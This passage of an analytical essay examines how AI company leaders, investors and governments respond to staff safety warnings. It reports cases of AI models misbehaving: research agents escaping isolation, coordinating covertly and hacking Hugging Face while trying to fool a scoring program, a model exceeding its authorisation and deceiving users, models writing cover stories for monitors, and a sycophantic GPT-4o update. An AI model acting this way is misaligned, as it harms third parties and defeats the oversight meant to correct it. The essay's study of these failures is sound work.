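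A six-week delay would not bankrupt a company with more than $100 billion in cash, but a two-year delay might. An executive who signed the company's contracts has already made such a long delay harder to choose, and the warning that would justify it may come from a researcher who has never seen those contracts.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it has to file an S-1, a document that describes its business and its risks. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. About 93 of the document's 335 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

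NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay to its base model and warned that pausing training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The company also disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. Afterwards it suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training.

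However, in the confidential draft that Wang and Soni read in September, Anthropic said that new models drive its usage and therefore its revenue. It said a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. It described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between that work, computing power and staff. Anthropic didn't disclose its safety spending in the draft, but it had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power it used for research in one week in July went to safety.

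By thezvi's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the core of the company's business plan is using its models to build better ones, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. CBS News reports that Anthropic also warned that new models might then develop too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. Both could be true, in which case competition is pushing Anthropic to accept a risk it has itself identified.

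Lawyers write the risk section of an S-1 largely to protect the company, since shareholders who were warned of a risk can't easily sue later for not being told about it. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such filings commonly contain long lists of risks. The 93 pages in Anthropic's filing are therefore weak evidence that its executives are very worried. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 pages, which suggests that Anthropic either sees more danger or prefers to disclose more of it.

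The warnings may still be useful to a cautious executive, because investors who bought shares after reading that safety pauses could delay revenue would have little reason to complain about one. thezvi thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

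### Structures that limit investors' power

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the founders wanted a structure that could commit the company to safety while still allowing it to make profits for investors. A board that delays a model for safety can point to this duty if shareholders object. But the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so the board could probably defend releasing the model too.

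Two special kinds of share determine who controls Anthropic. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board. The other is a single share, held by a company the seven founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Public shareholders can vote, but they cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

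The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that ordinary shareholders will have no say and must rely on the founders to do the right thing. This could both help and hurt safety, because shareholders can't force Anthropic to release a model early or to wait. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the company's trust, and he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

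The structure also leaves the founders' own money at risk. Their combined stake of about 10% of the company was worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, so if a safety delay lowered the share price by 5%, they would lose about $7.5 billion on paper. Taking votes away from outside investors doesn't remove the founders' temptation to avoid such delays, although people who already have billions may not care much about having more, and Amodei has accepted two delays this year.

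### How much investors care about safety

There is little direct evidence on this, and most of it comes from analysts and journalists rather than from people who manage money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's legal duty to the public could lead some investors to value its shares less highly. PitchBook (2026), which sells research on private investments, scored Anthropic's governance 8.0 before the listing and said that the S-1 could move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Its analysts wanted to know whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its status. They treated these as questions about the share price, and an unpredictable safety structure would count against the company.

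Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70–78 range it first proposed, despite 93 pages of warnings. That price doesn't show how buyers judged the risks. They may have thought the dangers were small, thought they were large but beyond their control, or not read the warnings. Lukas Muehlbauer, who analyses share offerings at the research firm IPOX, said that some didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

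Anthropic's shares rose again after it announced its November delay, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This isn't enough to show that investors reward caution, because shares move for many reasons and one day's movement can't separate them. Better evidence would come from a series of safety delays at several listed companies, with each company's share movement compared with that of similar shares on the same day. That series doesn't exist yet, because Anthropic is the first frontier AI company whose shares the public can buy, and it has been listed only since 19 November.

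### Philanthropic funders

A donor who funds safety research has, at least in principle, no shares to protect and can count the whole loss from a disaster. If a disaster would cause a loss of 100, a project that cuts its risk from 3% to 2.9% is worth 0.1 to society as a whole. A company that bears a tenth of the loss gains only 0.01 from the project. If the project costs 0.02, a company that cares only about its own money should turn it down, and a donor should fund it.

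Large donors often choose between causes by asking how big a problem is, how few other people work on it and what additional money would achieve. These criteria favour work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as independent evaluation or research on dangers that are unlikely to lead to lawsuits. Donors can still disagree about risk, just as people inside a company do. A donor who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% would value the same project a hundred times as highly as one who puts it at 0.1%, and neither would find out for years, if ever, whether the grant had worked.

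Donors may also depend on the companies more than they would like. Anthropic's employees have pledged some of their shares to charity, and thezvi explains that the company is giving employees special votes almost entirely in proportion to these pledges. A charity that held $1 billion in Anthropic shares would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to fund a $5 million investigation of Anthropic's safety tests. If the findings lowered the share price by 1%, the charity would lose $10 million, twice the grant. It could avoid most of this conflict by selling the shares before deciding what to fund.

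## Company decisions where staff warnings are on record

Contracts and share prices may push executives towards a release, but outsiders can seldom tell how much they influenced a particular decision. For a handful of decisions, employees, journalists or the company itself have revealed what staff advised and what leaders did next. Nobody has compiled the systematic record needed for a proper measurement, so this section relies on these few cases.

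### Google's Bard

Google built its chatbot Bard to compete with ChatGPT, whose success had reportedly led the company to declare a "code red". In February 2023 an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." About 7,000 colleagues viewed the message, according to PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*, and Digital Trends reports that scores of them agreed. Some of Bard's scuba diving advice would probably have led to serious injury or death, according to TweakTown's *Google was warned against launching 'cringeworthy' Bard AI, report claims*.

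Employees also took their concerns to Google's internal safety team, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In March 2023, the team of Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, evaluated Bard's risks and concluded that it could cause harm and was not ready. Gennai reportedly overruled that conclusion, and Google opened Bard to the public that month. She said the decision was not hers alone, according to 9to5Google.

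Bard did make things up after its launch, as did its rivals. In its published reply to a complaint that its ethics staff were demoralised and had been told not to get in the way of new products, Google said it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. It did not explain why its leaders thought the risk evaluation was wrong, if they did.

All of this comes from one Bloomberg investigation, which drew on internal documents and about 18 current and former employees. Documents are more reliable than memories of conversations, but people who view a message don't necessarily agree with it, and a plea in a group chat is not a risk assessment. The evaluation by Gennai's team matters more, but its estimates of how likely and how serious the harms were do not seem to be public.

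Google's leaders must have known that Bard made things up, because the product carried a notice that it might display inaccurate information. They and the testers had much the same facts, so they seem to have differed mostly in how much risk they would tolerate. Competition would have widened that difference. People could already get confidently wrong answers from ChatGPT, so executives may have thought that holding Bard back would spare users few errors. That is a fair point about trivia, but a diver who trusted Google more than a start-up might take advice from Bard that they would not have sought from ChatGPT.

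### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI overrode a much milder warning when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

Before a launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to the new model to catch faults that automated tests miss. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of them felt that one model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the fault as sycophancy. Staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while, but some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it.

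OpenAI does not name whoever decided to launch the update. They had to weigh these doubts against good scores on automated tests and a trial in which a small number of users had liked it. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

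OpenAI admitted that the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to block future launches over faults in behaviour, such as deception or made-up facts, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and even if users liked the model.

The trial deserved less weight than it got, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that an update is too flattering, and suppose users prefer 80% of overly flattering updates to the old version, and 60% of other updates. A favourable trial should raise the leader's estimate to 25%, whereas a leader who found the trial reassuring would lower it. If testers feel uneasy about half of overly flattering updates and 15% of others, their unease should raise the estimate further, to about 53%.

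This is a well-documented case because OpenAI admitted that it had overridden its own testers, which it had little to gain from doing. However, the company chose how to summarise their concerns, and its statement that the model felt slightly off could also describe a stronger warning, such as "please don't ship this". Staff also emphasised different causes in public. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who pointed to a system message with unintended effects, and the head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, who said that the company had not used people's feedback with enough nuance.

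The testers and the decision-makers seem to have had the same facts and to have agreed that a sycophantic model would be bad. Their estimates of the risk differed because the decision-makers gave more weight to numbers than to an expert's discomfort. The mistake is understandable, because testers who talk to a new model for days will often find something odd about it, and a company that held back every such model would release very little.

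### The e-mails about monitoring and the attack on Hugging Face

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, the two OpenAI employees mentioned earlier warned top executives about poor monitoring, and the executives responded by talking about the release schedule. The employees told The New York Times that no extra security measures followed. The newspaper's article, as carried by DT Next, reports that staff had raised such concerns for months. Staff had also asked about weaknesses in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and they said the company dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly.

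In May and June, OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. It had cut many of them off from the internet and from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. In July, during tests of their hacking ability, hundreds of AI agents running on these models worked together to break into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own network. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

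METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the program did not include the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed. The leaders responsible for the response to the outage either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant.

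The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and the company announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI learnt on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

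Neither of the two inquiries published in August links the attack to the ignored e-mails, which became public only at the end of September. OpenAI's account does not mention them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI to understand how the models behaved between 26 June and 13 July, a task that did not cover an exchange with executives months earlier. Nobody has published the text of the e-mails, so it is unclear whether they concerned these tests or others.

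Still, the failure resembles the warning. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag bad behaviour, and it used them on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on these tests. According to OpenAI, its current system would have caught the activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That claim may slightly overstate what the system could have done, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring and knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June but began stopping tests after another on 19 July. If staff typically acted on one alert in two, and monitoring gave a timely alert nine times out of ten, it would have prevented the attack about 45% of the time. Two alerts are far too few to establish a rate, but they are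 a reason not to assume that executives would have prevented everything by acting on the e-mails.

OpenAI had a better reason for leaving off its other safeguards. It wanted to learn what the models could do, and safeguards that restrain a model would hide some of that. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But monitoring mostly observes a model without restraining it, so the need to measure a model's full abilities doesn't justify leaving monitoring off.

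OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and needs to move faster. On the same day in August, the company wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its blog post that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

The evidence about the attack is strong because Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators each published an account. The evidence about the e-mails is decent but weaker. Reporters saw the messages but did not name the employees, and the newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

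OpenAI's staff and leaders differed in several ways over these months. The executives responded to the e-mails by discussing the timetable, which suggests they were willing to accept more risk than staff were, though they may also have thought an escape was very unlikely. The leaders of the July response had less information, because they did not know a fact that another team had known since May. The staff on call on 27 June saw the activity and misjudged it. They were not executives, so the events cannot be explained simply by careful staff and careless leaders.

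Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless" when he opened an inquiry in September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A reckless person knows about a danger and accepts it. That description may fit the executives who received the e-mails, which were not yet public at the time, but it fits the leaders of the July response poorly, because they did not know what they were dealing with.

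### The training pauses

After the attack, OpenAI's leaders acted on what their staff found. Company investigators reviewed old training records and discovered that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during the models' training. In some cases, training had rewarded this behaviour.

Besides pausing some of its training for two weeks, the company locked away the research model that had led the attack and used smaller training runs to check its safeguards. Its new rules require it to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, during all training and tests that involve tools. This appears close to what the two employees had wanted.

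The new rules did not end the problem, since another model's escape in September led to the 11-day stop.

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from OpenAI, which has a reason to present itself as careful after an embarrassment. But the company would find it hard to invent the pauses, because hundreds of employees would know whether their training runs had stopped. Outsiders can't see whether staff had asked for more. If researchers wanted a three-month pause and got two weeks, leaders and researchers could seem to agree while differing in how much risk they would accept.

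### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not. DT Next attributes the decision to concerns the company's researchers had raised.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's new model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain also described the model's level of deception as high, and that the model tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

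Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra did have the advantage of giving up less easily than earlier models. A customer who wants an agent to finish a long job would value that, but not if the agent finished it by using a password without permission.

The evidence is an on-the-record statement by a named executive, which is better evidence than most of the other cases have, but it doesn't show how the decision was made. Jain leads the safety work and is also part of management, so there may have been no disagreement to settle. People outside OpenAI can't check how often the model misbehaved, or whether earlier models that the company did release were much better.

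### Would OpenAI have stopped before the attack?

For the training pauses, the answer is probably no. OpenAI's leaders had received a warning about monitoring months before the attack and had kept to the schedule. They paused after agents had broken into another company, and OpenAI itself describes its delayed training runs as a response to the incident. (Astra's hacking ability was another reason for its stricter safeguards.)

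GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case, because OpenAI's leaders may not have needed a public scandal to hold back a model. In May 2025, long before the attack, the company had promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when users liked a model. It had also paused internal access to a model for long tasks, an episode it described in July. But the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, exceeding its authorisation, closely resembled what had just gone wrong, and might have seemed merely annoying in the spring.

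The timing also made a release unusually risky for the company itself. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had gone onto the websites of two US government agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The president was due to meet executives from several AI companies the next day. State attorneys general had asked OpenAI to keep its documents. OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by waiting, because customers already had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only that month.

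A leader can therefore change a decision without changing their estimate of the risk. In the earlier example, a company that bore a tenth of the loss would accept a risk of up to 10%. If senators, prosecutors and customers are watching, the company might bear four-tenths of the loss, and the limit falls to 2.5%. An executive who put the risk at 5% both before and after the scandal would release the model before it and hold the model back afterwards.

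Altman has said that the attack surprised him, which suggests that his estimate of the risk changed too. A safety team should care whether that change or the change in public attention mattered more, because attention may fade, while someone who has revised an estimate will probably still act on it next year.

### The dispute over unreleased models

By November 2026 the disagreement had shifted to models the public had never seen. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that some of the models that alarmed OpenAI and Anthropic employees hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many current control methods would then stop working.

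People debated whether to stop training new models, and also whether companies should keep their most capable models internal and release only products built with them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports that, since an unreleased research model led it.

It is unclear which executives had heard these warnings. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report names none of the employees who feared that leaders would put profits first, and includes no reply from executives to that particular charge. The article also quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who noticed attitudes among his acquaintances at the companies begin to change in June. He attributed this to more persistent models and to what staff were seeing in internal tests. This agrees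 with Mills's account, but Curran and Mills may be talking to the same people.

Six days after the report, on 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week training delay described earlier and said that Anthropic had also delayed the release of a new model. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he added that the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

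An Axios article reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) treats Amodei's statements about delays as confirmation of part of the November report. Those statements don't establish that staff had lost control of a model in tests or that executives were out of touch. The delays may also have been unrelated to the report, since six days is a short time to replan a frontier model's training.

In public, the leaders now sound much like the worried employees. Altman and Brockman wrote on the same day that an AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. If they mean it, leaders and staff may differ little in how large they think the risk is and disagree mainly about what to do. An employee who wants training to stop and a chief executive who postpones it by six weeks and asks for a law could have the same estimate of the risk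 but be willing to accept different amounts of it, or have different guesses about what competitors would do.

Others think both groups are wrong. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, an investor who advises the president on technology, said in September that the warnings were "becoming a panic", and after Amodei's November essay he accused Amodei of seeking rules that large companies could afford and start-ups could not. Huang has an obvious financial interest, because he sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down. Sacks's claim about who would gain from the rules, even if true, does not show that the danger is exaggerated.

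Outsiders will find the dispute hard to settle. If the companies don't release the models and no harm follows, the employees can credit the caution and Huang can say there was never anything to fear. Independent evaluators who had worked with the models could tell the public more than either the employees or Huang.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The warning about GPT-2 is the usual example of one that was too strong. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it had trained a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but would not publish the full version. Its staff feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

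Researchers and policy staff at OpenAI raised the concern about GPT-2, and the company's leaders adopted it and announced it under OpenAI's name, so staff and leaders were not in conflict. Amodei, then a senior research leader there, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. The objections came mostly from researchers outside OpenAI, who complained that they couldn't check the results and suspected the company of calling its model dangerous to make it sound more impressive.

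OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and no disaster followed. Before the release, two graduate students had built a model of similar size with about $50,000 worth of computing, so a determined group could have got around the restriction.

The warning therefore overestimated the danger of that model at that time, but it was more defensible than people sometimes assume. OpenAI could not have known in February how little misuse there would be, and the staged release let it find out with little downside, since researchers waited nine months for a model that was soon obsolete. If OpenAI had thought that there was a 5% chance of 100 units of harm, and that waiting would prevent half of it, the delay would have been justified if it did no more than 2.5 units of harm itself, whatever happened afterwards. People did later use more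 capable models to write spam and impersonate others, so the warning was partly right about the kinds of misuse, but several years early.

The episode may have made later warnings harder to believe. An executive who remembers the headlines about a text generator too dangerous to release has some reason to discount the next alarming memo. But a false alarm about a model that wrote paragraphs is weak evidence about the danger of a model that has already broken into another company.

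### The cases side by side

| Decision | What staff said | What leaders did | What followed | Main evidence | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Not ready, could cause harm | Launched it | False answers, as with rivals | Unnamed staff and internal documents | Tolerance |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Behaviour felt slightly off | Launched it | Reversal within days | OpenAI's own admission | Estimate |
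| E-mails on monitoring, 2026 | Tests lacked proper monitoring | Kept to the schedule | Attack on Hugging Face, with no established link | Messages that reporters saw | Probably tolerance |
| Repairs of early July 2026 | One team had seen warning signs in May | Made repairs and resumed tests | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's own account | Information |
| Training pauses, 2026 | Cheating had increased during training | Paused some work | Delays, and another escape in September | OpenAI's statements | None visible |
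| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Exceeded its instructions and misled users | Did not release it | No public release | A named executive | None visible |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Too dangerous to release | Delays at Anthropic, calls for limits | Unresolved | Unnamed sources | Tolerance or estimate |
| GPT-2, 2019 | People might misuse it | Released it in stages | Little misuse that anyone detected | OpenAI's statements | None inside the company |

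Leaders went ahead in half of these cases, but that is very weak evidence of how often they usually do. Suppose staff at the leading companies give 200 serious warnings in a year. Leaders heed 100 and ignore 100, and ten of the ignored ones end in visible harm. Reporters find out about eight of those ten, because people talk after an accident, but only 2% of the other 190. The public then reads about 12 or so warnings. Leaders ignored ten of these, and eight ended in harm. Across all 200 warnings, however, leaders ignored only half, and only 5% ended in harm.

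Companies can distort the sample in the other direction, since they like to announce cautious decisions. They don't announce the cases in which an executive read a warning memo, considered it and rejected it without any bad result. Such cases may be quite common, and they would count most in the executives' favour.

An earlier warning is also less damning when staff have given many others. If a company could have a serious accident in 50 equally likely ways, and staff have at some point written a worried message about 40 of them, there is an 80% chance that a reporter can find someone who predicted the next accident. To judge the executives who received the e-mails about monitoring, one would want to know how many other e-mails asked them to delay something that month, and how many of those turned out to matter.

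Witness accounts also have limits. Current employees usually speak anonymously, so readers can't tell whether two articles rely on the same people. Former employees, such as David Robinson, can write under their own names, but they can't see what the company has changed since they left, and some left because they were unhappy with it. Many of the remaining facts come from the companies themselves, which decide what to leave out.

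Six of the eight cases concern OpenAI alone. It has had more of the known incidents than other companies, but it has also published long accounts of its mistakes, and its staff talk to reporters. DT Next notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have reported escapes and attacks by their own models. Their employees may have warned them too. A company with no cases on record might have leaders who listen, staff who don't complain, or warnings that nobody has made public.

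Lawyers may uncover more about these decisions before researchers do. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack in August, according to Axios. Documents from such an investigation could show who read the warnings and how they replied. But prosecutors request documents about a specific accident, so the warnings that leaders heeded will mostly remain undisclosed.

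## How governments weigh expert warnings

Before an attack, officials depend mostly on what companies, scientists and government testers tell them, and few of those people can make anyone act on a warning. A state attorney general can demand a company's documents after an attack.

### How findings reach officials

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, some before release, and studies how they misbehave. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. The equivalent American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, gets $10 million.

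Both institutes can only advise. AISI's testing of companies' models is voluntary, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, so a developer that expected a bad result could presumably decline. The Trump administration also blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the latest models, though AISI's tests had resumed by October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In September, speakers at an event in Parliament called for a law to put the institute on a statutory footing (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Such a law could require companies to submit models they sell in Britain, but it couldn't bind the US government.

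The International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. It gives ministers in different countries the same facts to start from. But a long review of published research is a poor way to warn them about a model that a company finished last month.

To weigh expert warnings, officials need to hear from the companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Officials met the large developers at the White House in August but kept the rulebook private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The next month a group of organisations asked the administration to publish it so that Congress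 could use it in writing laws (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Legislators and executive officials therefore had different information about the government's policy.

British parliamentary committees can question ministers and publish recommendations, which the government normally answers and may reject. Congressional committees have more power because they can compel testimony and draft bills, but neither kind of committee can order a company to hold back a model.

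### From the Hugging Face attack to a voluntary accord

The US government can block access to AI models. On 12 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A lack of power therefore can't fully explain why the government relied on voluntary promises after the attack.

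When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Trump disagreed almost at once. By 14 September he had pushed back against calls for safety rules three times in three days (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). He called the warnings exaggerated, blamed unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also wrote that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

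Two days later Congress heard the opposite view. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited senators of both parties to a private briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Cotra had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, so the senators could question someone who had studied the agents' behaviour first-hand, instead of hearing about it through several managers.

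Hinton called the attack a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI. Asked how long legislators had to act, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). The attack is well documented, but the one-year deadline is Hinton's own judgement, based partly on how quickly other researchers have shortened their forecasts. A senator could therefore accept that the attack happened without accepting the deadline.

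Some senators were already negotiating a bill and considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

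On the same day, executives of six companies signed the White House pledge on outside auditors mentioned earlier, a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised to work with an auditor or evaluator, monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). That closely describes what OpenAI's agents had done in July, so the incidents evidently influenced the text.

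Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord doesn't set a common test method or provide for a government-appointed auditor (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different amounts of testing.

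The administration added some dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The dates are an improvement because a reporter can check in January whether each company has hired an auditor, though it will be much harder to check whether the auditor saw anything important.

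Trump has rejected new rules but has not ruled out all government action. He has created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February if counted from the announcement on 4 October. It will also consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Its vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of these companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)).

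In November the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Several AI bills are circulating, but legislators haven't agreed on what a final one should contain or whether it should override state laws (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, hopes the parties will find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*), so ending a filibuster looks more achievable than overriding a veto.

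### Britain's missing AI bill

The British government has been friendlier to the warnings but has not passed a law either. In July 2024 it promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later it had produced neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for the new session of Parliament, contained no AI bill, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

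The government's own testers at AISI have studied what they call cheating, in which a model does something outside its task or breaks a rule the testers gave it. Their work suggests that as models become more capable, their cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging, especially in cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Ministers can't tell from this finding how likely a disaster is, or whether a law would make one less likely.

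In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could override the authorities and seriously damage national security. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, without government support. The government has rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut off a model in an emergency.

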